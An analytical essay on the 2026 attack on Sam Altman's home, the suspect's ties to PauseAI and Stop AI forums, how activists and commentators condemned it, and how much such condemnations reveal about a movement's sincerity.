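Early on Friday, April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Fortune (2026) reported that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Security guards confronted him, and police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt in either incident. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials say he had a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction."

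San Francisco prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, and Newsday reported possible sentences of 19 years to life. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) adds two federal charges, possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property. Federal law counts a homemade firebomb as a firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May.

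In July his lawyer said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now getting treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, but that his lawyers weren't asking for it at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to determine whether prosecutors have enough evidence for a trial. It is unclear whether the hearing took place that day or how it went.

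It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. This is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative could have made the call without knowing of any plan. But PauseAI had already called him "a lone individual" in April, when nobody could be sure of that.

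On Sunday, April 12, two days after the attack, the police arrested two people over a gunshot, and The San Francisco Standard reported that Altman's home seemed to have been the target again. OpenAI said the next morning that the incident had nothing to do with Altman. Some of the condemnations use the plural "attacks," but there is no known connection between the gunshot and Moreno-Gama or any of the protest groups.

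### What he wrote on the groups' forums

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says that none of them explicitly called for violence, but that its moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him "out of caution." He had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and went to no events.

PauseAI's statement doesn't quote the ambiguous message. Goldman quotes a message from December 3, 2025, that may be the same one: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Those words are chilling after a firebombing, but someone urging people to write to Congress could also have posted them.

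PauseAI banned him after news of the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, which was the group's standard process for a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realized that investigators might need them. To its credit, PauseAI disclosed this voluntarily, though it didn't say how many messages had already been deleted or whether it could restore them. The standard process was a bad one because groups often ban people for threats or stalking, and the messages may be the best evidence in those cases too.

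His contact with Stop AI was much shorter. He joined the group's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm "yes," and he never posted there again. The answer was right, but Stop AI doesn't mention anyone asking him what he had wanted to say. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* dates the exchange to early 2026, at most a few months after Kirchner disappeared, so the group had recent experience of what such a question might mean. People do ask strange things on public forums, and a private message might have achieved nothing, but it would have taken little effort.

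He gave the plainest warning sign in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, *The Last Invention*, where he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs," a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive. PauseAI's moderators had seen an ambiguous message, and Stop AI's had seen an odd question. There is no sign that the moderators or the hosts told one another what they had seen. PauseAI and Stop AI are hardly on speaking terms, so they were unlikely to.

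A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had heard that Stop AI and PauseAI both explicitly rejected the suspect's "open interest in violence." That matches Stop AI's account but overstates PauseAI's response, since PauseAI's own account describes only a warning about an ambiguous message.

### When a forum user counts as a member

Both groups say that Moreno-Gama was never a member. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan calls him "a 20-year-old PauseAI member" who "held six community roles." Tan blames the whole movement for the attack, so he had a reason to make the connection sound close, just as PauseAI had a reason to make it sound distant.

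The two accounts may not conflict. On Discord, a "role" is a label attached to an account. Many servers let users choose roles that show where they live or what interests them, while other roles come with powers such as deleting messages. Someone could therefore have six roles on a server without holding any position in the organization that runs it. Tan doesn't say what the six roles were, and PauseAI's statement doesn't mention them, though PauseAI could have settled the question by listing them.

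A sensible test of membership is whether the person and the group have taken on obligations to each other. A volunteer, for example, signs an agreement and does some work, and the group provides training and supervision in return. As far as anyone has shown, Moreno-Gama did neither of these things, so by this test he was not a member of PauseAI.

The comparison isn't perfect, though, because PauseAI also finds volunteers through its server. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that he "didn't get any further in onboarding," which implies that he had taken the first step. He remained at that stage for two years, and PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he was still posting in the weeks before the attack. "Newcomer" still describes him better than "member" or "stranger."

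A group should apply the same test of membership in good times and bad. If it counts every Discord account when it boasts about its size, it can't disown an account holder who comes under police investigation. It also shouldn't rely too heavily on paperwork, because someone who had organized several marches without signing the agreement would be a member in any sense that matters to the public.

Both sides also seem to overestimate what Moreno-Gama's membership status shows. It tells us whether PauseAI had authority over him, but a group's messages can affect people it has no authority over. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the attack, points out that nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and how much he was drawn to the server because he already held similar views. Either could be true of a volunteer or of someone who never posted.

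### The statements compared

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded on the day of the attack with a five-sentence statement from its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre. PauseAI's statement was several times as long. Stop AI posted on X on April 14. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, spoke on April 13 to a reporter, and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried his remarks. Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and David Krueger each published an essay or blog post. Nate Soares of MIRI also wrote about the attack at length, but the table covers only a short post of his that Mowshowitz quotes. For Stop AI, the table relies on what Goldman and Duffy reported.

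| Speaker | Condemns without qualification | Concern for Altman | Reasons | Denies a link | Defends the cause | Promises change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Yes | Yes | Moral | Not mentioned | No | No |
| PauseAI | Yes | Yes | Moral | Yes, in detail | Yes, at length | No, promises to continue as before |
| Stop AI | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes | None reported | No, but points to its current leaders |
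| Yudkowsky | Opposes it throughout, without a formal condemnation | Yes | Mostly strategic | Suggests the attacker was a rogue | Yes, at length | No |
| Soares (short post) | Treats violence as a bad strategy | No | Strategic | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | Both | Says PauseAI isn't responsible for everyone on its server | Yes | Asks others to drop certain phrases |
| Krueger | Yes, but says he understands the anger | No | Mostly strategic | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
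| Covarrubias | Yes | Calls the attacks "horrifying" | Moral | Says blaming the AI safety community isn't appropriate | Briefly | Calls for ongoing work against radicalization |

An empty cell doesn't necessarily mean a statement was inadequate. Soares was answering the claim that even talking about extinction incites violence, and replied that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." A reply that short won't always include sympathy for the victim. Krueger had joined other advocates in denouncing the attack on social media the same day. Mowshowitz complains, with some justification, that critics set impossible standards and fault each condemnation for whatever it left out.

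FLI's statement is the best of these for someone who only wants to know where an organization stands. Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and sent good wishes to Altman and his family. He didn't mention the dangers of AI, so he couldn't be accused of using the attack to promote FLI's views. He also condemned whoever was responsible and asked for punishment "to the fullest extent of the law," which sounds harsher now that the defense has described the suspect as a psychotic young man. Aguirre couldn't have known that on Friday, and he may not have known that the suspect used a server belonging to PauseAI, a group FLI funds.

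PauseAI also condemned the attack without reservation, saying that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones." But in most of its statement, PauseAI describes the suspect's record on the server, argues that experts share its concern about AI, and criticizes commentators for exploiting the attack to discredit the movement. PauseAI had to answer people who were calling the suspect its activist. But it called those commentators "opportunistic" in the same text that used the attack to explain why the world needs PauseAI. It would have done better to publish only a short condemnation at first and defend its cause a few days later.

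Stop AI wrote that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism." "Always" is a strong word for a group whose cofounder allegedly put its leader in the hospital, even if one counts that as a private quarrel rather than activism. Goldman's report of the post mentions the removal of both founders without giving a reason, but Duffy reports that they were removed for making "provocative statements regarding violence." Guido Reichstadter's removal may therefore have had something to do with violent language, and not only with the internal disputes that Morgan describes. The phrase is oddly mild for Kirchner, who by Stop AI's own earlier account had done much more than make statements.

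Yudkowsky's essay is the hardest to fit into the table because it has no sentence of condemnation like Aguirre's. Most of it argues that violence wouldn't work and that only law could. But he plainly wishes Altman well. He hopes that Altman need fear only the lawful force that applies to everyone, and not "fire in the night," and he ends by saying that he wants to save everyone, "Sam Altman too." This is warmer than most conventional condemnations, though a reader looking for one might miss it.

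Yudkowsky also addresses part of the essay to "impressionable young people who may consider themselves humanity's defenders." He tells them that opponents who taunt activists for not attacking anyone want a fight because they expect to gain from it, so the taunts are evidence that violence would help the other side. This inference goes a little too far, since many people taunt others just for fun or to accuse them of hypocrisy. But it is a clever argument to make to someone tempted by violence, because it appeals to their loyalty to the cause instead of asking them to be less loyal.

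Mowshowitz, by contrast, opens by saying that violence and threats of violence are unacceptable: "Period. Ever. No exceptions." The forum post *Taking political violence seriously* objects that such wording doesn't help people who feel drawn to violence. Its author was surprised to learn that a friend felt that way, and came to think that people with strong moral principles rarely consider violence a real option, so they don't argue against it thoroughly. The objection seems right about the friend, who needs an argument and probably someone to talk to. It is less convincing as a criticism of Mowshowitz, who gives reasons later in his piece. A frightened OpenAI employee doesn't want to read an open-minded discussion of whether to attack OpenAI. It is hard to write one text for both readers, which is a good reason for a movement to have several people writing.

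### PauseAI as the peaceful alternative

In the most disputed passage of its statement, PauseAI says that without organized, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone, without community, without accountability" and with no one urging restraint. PauseAI calls that "a far more dangerous world" and says the organization exists to prevent it.

Mowshowitz believed that PauseAI sincerely opposed violence, but thought that this kind of talk risked inflaming things further "without much to gain." He quoted PauseAI as saying that it "is that peaceful path." The statement on PauseAI's website expresses the same idea in different words, as a "constructive, peaceful, and democratic pathway," so he may have seen a different version.

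As a description of how people behave, this claim resembles the argument by Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore for giving people something other than violence to do. Moreno-Gama's two years on PauseAI's server do little to support the claim. PauseAI could fairly answer that he never came to a protest or joined a campaign, so he never took the peaceful path. But in that case, having a peaceful path available wasn't enough, and PauseAI would need to explain how it gets isolated people to take it.

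The passage is also badly placed. It comes right after PauseAI calls on the world's decision makers "to play their part in the democratic process" by responding to citizens who choose lawful methods. Someone already suspicious of PauseAI could read the two together as "listen to us, or you'll have to deal with them." That reading is unfair, because the statement firmly condemns the attack and PauseAI never says that the violence would stop if it got its way. But PauseAI could easily have prevented this reading by leaving the demand out.

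PauseAI seems to have learned from this. Its April statement called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for," which describes PauseAI's own values. Its later post about respectful dialogue calls acts of violence "morally wrong," which is simpler and applies to everyone, including people who have never heard of PauseAI. Where the post says that despair can lead to such acts, it adds in the same sentence that they are "fundamentally unacceptable."

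### Predictions that sound like excuses or threats

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told a reporter that he wouldn't be surprised by violence related to AI. It would be very strange to take that as a threat, because Pape studies political violence and isn't demanding anything from AI companies. If an activist says the same thing outside a company's office, with a sign telling it to shut down, the staff hear a prediction and a demand from the same person, and it is natural for them to connect the two. The activist may still be just as sincere as Pape and dread the violence just as much.

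They have some reason to. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told CNN that violent outbursts have sometimes made the moderate parts of a movement more credible, and that the movement against AI was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe. If he is right, peaceful groups could end up with more bargaining power because of an attack they condemned. Yudkowsky thinks that violence hurts his side, but he sees the difficulty. He writes that it makes sense for society to penalize factions that appear to benefit from violence, since otherwise their leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. (He adds that society had gone too far in this direction, given that some of his opponents were openly goading people to attack.)

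Saying that an attack was the inevitable result of what AI companies are doing can also excuse the attacker, because it implies that he had no choice. Yet millions of people are afraid of AI or angry about it, and almost none of them throw firebombs, so the attacker must have made a choice. This is why "what did you expect" is on Mowshowitz's list of things to stop saying. The worst effect may be on someone who is still deciding whether to attack, and who learns from such remarks that plenty of people will blame the victim.

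Krueger wrote that he understood why outrage at AI companies might provoke violence, and recalled Martin Luther King's remark that a riot is "the language of the unheard." King also condemned riots in the speech best known for that line. People who study violence have to be able to explain it without excusing it, and Krueger's post opposes violence throughout, so it would be unreasonable to read his remark as an excuse. Krueger's remark would be much riskier as a standalone social media post, because most people would see it without the surrounding text.

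Some warnings avoid the problem by asking the speaker's own side to act. Mowshowitz expected tensions to rise and concluded that keeping things peaceful would take more work over time. Covarrubias said that arguments about such high stakes can be "misinterpreted as justification for extreme action," and that people in AI safety therefore have to work to prevent radicalization. Neither asked an AI company for anything in return. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI came closer to the problem when he told CNN that "much darker movements" could rise, but he said it to explain why peaceful groups should keep up with what is happening.

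### Reichstadter's statement

Reichstadter also made a statement after the attack. Mowshowitz linked to it and called it "quite bad," but didn't quote it or explain what was wrong with it. He doesn't accuse Reichstadter of approving of the attack. His criticism comes right after his complaint about PauseAI's wording and begins with "Similarly," which suggests that he was objecting to inflammatory language.

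Mowshowitz puts some of the phrases on his list in quotation marks, including "inevitable result" and "brought this on themselves." He doesn't attribute them to Reichstadter or anyone else, and they may have been his own examples.

Reichstadter's 2024 post about AI developers and bullets, which was a kind of prediction, gives people reason to be suspicious of him. But he has also repeatedly called for nonviolent action.

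Mowshowitz also described him as "StopAI's Guido Reichstadter," though Stop AI says it had removed him the year before. If a writer who follows these groups closely got this wrong, or at least used an outdated description, most of the public can't be expected to know who speaks for Stop AI. The group could have announced his departure in 2025, when it would have looked like a decision about Reichstadter rather than a response to bad publicity.

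### What the groups offered to change

None of the groups is known to have announced a new rule after the attack. PauseAI said it would "continue" to build a peaceful movement, condemn violence and moderate its forums. Fournes told CNN the group would "double down on what we've always done." Stop AI pointed to its current leaders, who were already in place when the suspect visited its forum.

Yudkowsky writes that leaders have some responsibility to ask their people to behave, that they do ask, and that this is about as much as anyone should expect of a civic movement. He says they can't succeed every time because some people are mentally ill. Moreno-Gama may be an example, if the defense is right about his psychosis. Mowshowitz expects more. He wants a group to treat violent people echoing its rhetoric as "a wake up call," even if the group isn't to blame.

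Mowshowitz's standard seems better, and a group could meet it without admitting guilt or toning down its beliefs about AI. Moderators roughly followed their rules and the attack happened anyway, so it was worth asking whether the rules could be improved. PauseAI could stop deleting the messages of people it bans. Stop AI could have someone write privately to the next newcomer who asks whether he may talk about violence. The two groups could also agree to tell each other about people who worry them, despite their quarrels over tactics. None of this would be certain to stop an attack, and a disturbed person might avoid the forums. But someone who had seen everything Moreno-Gama wrote in different places would have had much better grounds for calling the police than any one moderator did.

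## Whether outsiders have reason to believe the commitments

Most people will never meet Holly Elmore or read PauseAI's safeguarding rules. They see a headline about a firebomb, then a statement from a group that says it abhors violence, and have to decide whether to believe it. People may distrust such statements for different reasons. They may suspect that the leaders are insincere, that the leaders are sincere but have little control over their followers, or that even a sincere and disciplined group spreads a message that makes violence by strangers more likely.

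A disavowal of violence is mainly evidence about whether the leaders are sincere. It may also help them a little in controlling their followers, since a young man who admires Yudkowsky might listen when Yudkowsky tells him that attacks only help the other side. But it is almost no evidence about whether the message itself is dangerous, because the message could still lead some followers to violence even if the leaders sincerely oppose it and always warn against it.

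People can also break promises they made sincerely. Sam Kirchner promised nonviolence many times before he allegedly beat a colleague, and he may well have meant it at the time.

### Why condemnations are weak evidence

A group's condemnation of violence can be very weak evidence that the group is sincere. The numbers in this example are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones. Of 200 protest groups, half sincerely reject violence and half secretly approve of it. After an attack, 99 of the sincere groups condemn it, and so do 95 of the insincere ones, because they want to keep their donors and avoid the police. That makes 194 condemnations, 99 of them sincere. Reading a group's condemnation should therefore raise the estimated chance that the group is sincere only from 50% to about 51%.

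Outsiders would learn more from a group's silence than from a condemnation. Only one sincere group and five insincere ones said nothing, so a silent group has about a 17% chance of being sincere. Groups therefore have a good reason to keep condemning violence, even though nobody learns much from the condemnations.

Now suppose that each group discovers that one of its cofounders may be dangerous. Of the 100 sincere groups, 70 report the cofounder to the police, while the other 30 can't bring themselves to do it or hope to handle it privately. Only 10 of the insincere groups report theirs. Of the 80 groups that report, 70 are sincere, so a report should raise your belief that a group is sincere from 50% to about 88%.

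An action is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a sincere group is likelier to take it than an insincere one. The ratio is 99 to 95 for the condemnation, which is nearly even, and seven to one for the report. Stronger wording doesn't help much, because an insincere group can use it too. In a 2024 article that she quotes in Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt noted that PauseAI and Stop AI didn't permit "even joking about violence," but she thought there was still "a need for stronger condemnation." A better question might have been what the groups did when somebody made such a joke.

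The example also shows why reasonable people can look at the same act and still disagree. Someone who started out thinking a group had only a 10% chance of being sincere should move to about 44% after the report, which is a big change but still leaves them thinking the group is probably lying.

The least certain number is the 10% of insincere groups that would make a report. Stop AI's members may have called the police because they were afraid of Kirchner themselves. If 40% of insincere groups would make a report for that reason, the report would raise a 50% belief that the group is sincere to only about 64%. But fear for their own safety doesn't explain why they also tried to warn the AI companies, whose doors they had been blocking, or why they published his name.

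### Ranking what the groups have done

The table ranks the movement's acts by how much each should change an outsider's view of whether the movement is sincere, with the strongest first. The order is a judgment, and someone could reasonably swap neighboring rows.

| Act | Why an insincere group might not do it | What weakens it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI expelled Kirchner, reported him to the police, tried to warn AI companies and named him publicly | It embarrassed the group and cost it a cofounder just before a trial it had planned for months | Members may have been afraid of him |
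| Elmore removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from PauseAI's circle | She lost two committed organizers when few people were watching | They disagreed about breaking the law, not about hurting people |
| PauseAI disclosed that a moderator had deleted some of the Altman suspect's messages, and PauseAI US disclosed a 2024 protest with Kirchner | Both facts made the groups look worse | Reporters might have found out anyway |
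| PauseAI US rejects violent-looking signs, and moderators warn or ban people who talk about violence | Strict rules annoy supporters | They cost little, and outsiders rarely see them at work |
| The groups promised nonviolence before any incident | A promise may put off recruits who want rougher tactics | It demands little until somebody has to enforce it |
| The groups condemned the attack on Altman's home | Hardly any reason | Nearly everyone condemns such attacks |

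Stop AI had the most alarming member, but it also has the strongest single piece of evidence in its favor, because it reported that member, who was a cofounder. A group can only show that it would report a cofounder if a cofounder gives it reason to. As far as anyone knows, PauseAI and PauseAI US have never faced that test, so their cleaner records are weaker evidence of whether they would report a friend.

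It is unclear whether PauseAI's withdrawal of its endorsement from the leaders of PauseAI US shows that its commitment to nonviolence is sincere. PauseAI lost an ally and started a public quarrel, which an insincere group would probably avoid. But the dispute was about personal attacks in speech rather than violence, and some people suspected that PauseAI was trying to please funders.

Yudkowsky has no protest group to discipline, but in 2012 he proposed deleting violent posts from LessWrong. The proposal annoyed many of his own readers, and few people outside the forum cared at the time what its users wrote. It therefore seems better evidence of his commitment than anything he wrote after the firebombing, though he made it partly to protect the site's image.

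Some of the groups' conduct weakens their credibility. Guido Reichstadter's 2024 post about AI developers and bullets apparently had no consequences for about a year, if it ever had any, although Stop AI supposedly didn't allow even jokes about violence. Tan makes a more serious accusation against PauseAI, that when someone flagged violent rhetoric on its chat server, the moderators deleted the warning "instead of acting on it." Moderators sometimes have good reason to remove a public accusation and deal with it privately. But if Tan is right that PauseAI's moderators did nothing afterwards, the incident is evidence of poor control, and perhaps of not caring enough.

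### Critics who think the groups are pretending

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes people who say that the movement believes in violence and that its statements to the contrary are "just PR." He doesn't name anyone who put it that way, but he quotes João Camargo, who replied to one writer, "No one believes you actually think this." Others he quotes accept that the activists won't hurt anyone, and conclude from this that their talk of extinction must be fake. One of them, Trey Goff, told activists to "Have the courage of your convictions or STFU."

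No condemnation could satisfy both kinds of critic, because a more convincing rejection of violence would make Goff more certain that the activists don't believe their own warnings. Both kinds of critic rely on the argument that believing AI threatens human extinction logically leads to violence, which is a bad argument whether or not the activists are sincere.

The groups benefit from condemning attacks, as critics who talk about public relations point out. PauseAI states in its own code that violence would undermine its message. If the groups would condemn attacks whether or not they meant it, their condemnations are only weak evidence that they oppose violence, but not evidence that they support it.

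Tan thinks Yudkowsky's refusal to use violence is "strategic, not moral." When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking datacenters himself, Yudkowsky asked whether the journalist, on seeing a headline saying he had done so, would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan finds this reply revealing because Yudkowsky didn't say that violence was wrong. Yudkowsky has given moral reasons elsewhere, and even a purely strategic refusal can be sincere. Tan's point is stronger as a worry about whether the refusal would last.

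He goes further by describing an "unspoken agreement" in the movement that the attacker's "greatest sin was bad timing, not method." This is his most damaging claim about the movement's sincerity, and he offers very little support for it. He mentions that on the night of the attack, Nate Soares wrote that Altman was "doing terrible stuff." But plenty of people think a politician is doing terrible things and would be horrified if someone burned down the politician's house.

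Mowshowitz believes that almost everyone prominent in the movement sincerely opposes violence. He knows many of these people and shares their fears, so he is better informed than most outsiders but less neutral. He also says that condemning violence does not excuse anyone "unless it is clear to all that you mean it," and he criticizes PauseAI and Reichstadter in the same post. A writer who only wanted to protect the movement would probably have left this criticism out.

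### Whether the warnings make violence more likely

Weiss-Blatt's case is stronger than the accusations of pretense because it applies even if the commitments are sincere. She told Goldman that Elmore is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom." She added that when well-known writers keep insisting that extinction is close, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action."

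She also deserves some credit for anticipating trouble. In early December 2024, about a year before the OpenAI lockdown, she asked on Twitter, "Is the StopAI movement creating the next Unabomber?" and illustrated the question with a remark by Kirchner. (The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, sent bombs to scientists and others for nearly twenty years because he thought modern technology was a disaster.) Her prediction was only partly right. Kirchner's own friends later reported him to the police, but he isn't known to have attacked anyone at an AI company.

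Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that apocalyptic warnings might lead to violence because people who think the end is near may tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares this with the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to make its followers feel they had to act at once. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came from the online rationalist community, where worries about AI are common. The dead include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, and none is known to have been killed for working on AI, so the case is weaker evidence about the effects of AI warnings than it first appears.

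Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said that "we are living in the end times." She uses it to show how common apocalyptic thinking is, but it also suggests that such thinking very rarely leads to violence by itself. If it often did, the United States, with around a hundred million such believers, would be far more dangerous than it is. Something else has to be present, perhaps isolation, mental illness, or a particular person to blame.

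Tan calls the attack on Altman and two other incidents the "predictable endpoint of a specific ideology." He has a decent case for Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the firebombing. By Tan's account, Moreno-Gama used PauseAI's server to recommend Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and wrote in January 2026 that extinction was "nearly certain." But in another of Tan's incidents, in Indianapolis that April, somebody fired 13 rounds at a city councilman's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers." People oppose datacenters because of noise, water and electricity bills, and nobody has shown that the attacker had any interest in superintelligence. The shooting is better evidence that people can turn violent over AI without hearing that it might kill everyone.

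Mauro Lubrano, an extremism researcher at the University of Bath, gives more examples of this kind in *A Silent Escalation* (2026). An anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, on the night of the Indianapolis shooting. A few days earlier, police in Rome had detained a man who opposed industrial civilization and allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. Lubrano sees the attack on Altman as part of a recent rise in violence against technology that had mostly gone unnoticed. Mowshowitz expects that over the next several years, most violence by people worried about AI will have nothing to do with extinction.

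Lubrano says that anti-technology extremists want to get rid of technology altogether, which even Stop AI doesn't want to do. He told Goldman that "it's easy to conflate all of these groups" and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the groups' mere existence. In his own article, he writes that activists who call for regulation "should not be mistaken for or treated as anti-technology extremists," and that repressing their concerns could make violence more likely.

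Elmore gave Goldman a similar reply from the movement's side. She felt that people were smearing PauseAI US by linking it to the attack, and hoped that once the public knew more about AI, "it's not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush."

Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt can both be right. He mostly describes what the groups want and how governments should treat them, while she describes how their words might affect a vulnerable reader. Answering her question would require comparing rates of violence among people who have absorbed extinction warnings and similar people who haven't. Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, so nobody can currently make that comparison well.

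Some critics call warnings about AI "stochastic terrorism," meaning speech likely to set off an attack, though nobody can predict who will carry it out. Mowshowitz quotes another commentator, Tenobrus, who calls the term unfalsifiable and a way to blame opponents for things they had nothing to do with. That fairly describes how people often use the term. But a message could slightly raise the number of attacks, and better data could test whether it does.

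If frightening talk is dangerous, much of the danger comes from the AI companies themselves, since a frightened young person who has never heard of PauseAI can still hear the head of OpenAI say that the fear is justified. In 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." After the firebombing, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics." Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls the earlier statement and finds that his call for calm "does ring hollow." Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a related concern that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

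This doesn't clear the activists of responsibility, since more than one group can contribute to the same risk. But it makes it harder to know how much of the risk would disappear if the activists stopped speaking out. Platformer also argues that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn violent, and it criticizes OpenAI for lobbying against several such laws. On that view, PauseAI's meetings with legislators might reduce the risk of violence even while its warnings add to it.

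### Penalties and taunts

Yudkowsky accepts one of the doubters' main concerns. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that it makes sense for society to penalize a faction that seems to gain from violence, even if its leaders disclaim the violence. Otherwise, a cynical leader could arrange an attack that frightens legislators into passing a law the faction wants, then escape all blame by condemning it. If the public trusts the whole faction less after an attack, leaders no longer gain by arranging one.

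This reasoning doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular leader is sincere. Outsiders can't reliably tell honest leaders from cynical ones, so the penalty falls on both. That is unfair to the honest leaders, though they can understand the reason for it.

Yudkowsky counters that if every attack by somebody worried about AI discredits the movement, its opponents have a reason to provoke attacks. He compares this to a march where local police who oppose the marchers' cause let looters join and then prevent the marchers from stopping them, so that the march looks like a riot. He thinks some accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, behaved in much this way by taunting activists before and after the attack on Altman.

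Mowshowitz collected several of these taunts, some from a thread Yudkowsky started. Somebody asked Elmore, "why don't you go bomb a data center?" An account called bone wrote that if activists really believed what they said and were still unwilling to be violent, "it means they are cowards." Another commentator, Teortaxes, called this kind of taunt "a bad faith attempt to elicit a desirable mistake."

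Some of the people posting were probably just sneering, and would have been shocked if Elmore's followers had taken them seriously. Yudkowsky describes them as "bad apples and not a bad barrel," and notes that others on their side objected. But a disturbed reader may not know that a taunt is a joke. If activists have to be careful with the word "murderer," their opponents have to be at least as careful about telling people to bomb things.

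Some threats also target critics of AI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said in April that an investor had called for violence against him. Mowshowitz also describes accelerationists who call anyone who delays AI a murderer, on the grounds that AI might cure diseases.

Society could reduce both temptations by making the penalty depend on what a group does. A group that ignored a warning or quietly kept a violent member should lose more trust than one that called the police. Leaders would then have a reason to watch their own people and report dangerous ones, and a taunter would gain less from an attack by someone the group had never met.

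Yudkowsky asks for more disapproval of the people doing the taunting. He also thinks speech about important matters shouldn't be "held hostage to the whim of any madman."

### How companies and governments behave

AI companies have to decide how to treat these groups, whatever they say in public. In September 2026, the investigative reporter Boguslaw described Anthropic's security work in The American Prospect. The month before, the company had advertised for an intelligence specialist to track threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism." The advertisement doesn't distinguish between peaceful and violent activism. Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

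Boguslaw also found a 2025 podcast in which Anthropic's security managers discussed Samdesk, a company Anthropic pays to detect risks. Samdesk once gave them about an hour's notice that a protest had been moved forward, and they sent a traveling executive through a hotel's service entrance to avoid it. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows worrying individuals over time through a "person-of-interest process" to catch "escalation patterns early." Boguslaw calls the approach "pre-crime," after the science fiction idea of arresting people before they do anything, while the managers spoke of "proactive and predictive" work.

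Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered the same story under the headline *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). The article describes Anthropic as monitoring people who are lawfully exercising free speech. That worry is reasonable, especially when a job advertisement lists activism alongside terrorism. The hotel story is much less troubling, since knowing where a public protest will be isn't the same as spying on the people who attend.

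Anthropic's monitoring doesn't prove that it thinks the groups are lying about nonviolence. A company would keep watch even if it was 99% sure that a group was sincere, because missing a single attacker could lead to a death, while watching a hundred peaceful protesters only wastes some money. It might also keep watch because the groups can't vouch for people outside them, or because sit-ins block doors.

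Reports to the police are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to both articles, which rely on The San Francisco Standard, Anthropic told police in 2025 about a user who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." The company wouldn't give police the messages, citing its internal policy. Police didn't arrest the man, who later said he was "just fucking around."

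It is hard to blame Anthropic for calling about that message, but the police needed to see his words to judge whether he was serious. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He also warned that as more people come to hate AI companies, the companies will feel more pressure "to over-disclose," even about people the police shouldn't be targeting. A rise in such reports might therefore reflect companies' nervousness rather than a growing danger from activists.

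Other companies are spending more on security too. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that major AI firms are hiring experts in national security and counterterrorism, and that the FBI has promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively. AlterNet also reports that SpaceX, which now owns an AI business, paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, twice what it had paid two years earlier. Musk has many kinds of enemies, so that figure doesn't measure the threat from people who fear AI.

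Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Anti-Tech Violent Extremism Related to AI*, reported in May that federal authorities had adopted the category "anti-tech violent extremism," and that a New York intelligence bureau thought rapid progress in AI might set off large protests and unrest in big cities. The Spectator reports that officials use a shorter phrase, "anti-tech extremism." Without the word "violent," the label could cover anybody with strong views about technology, not only people who use or plan violence.

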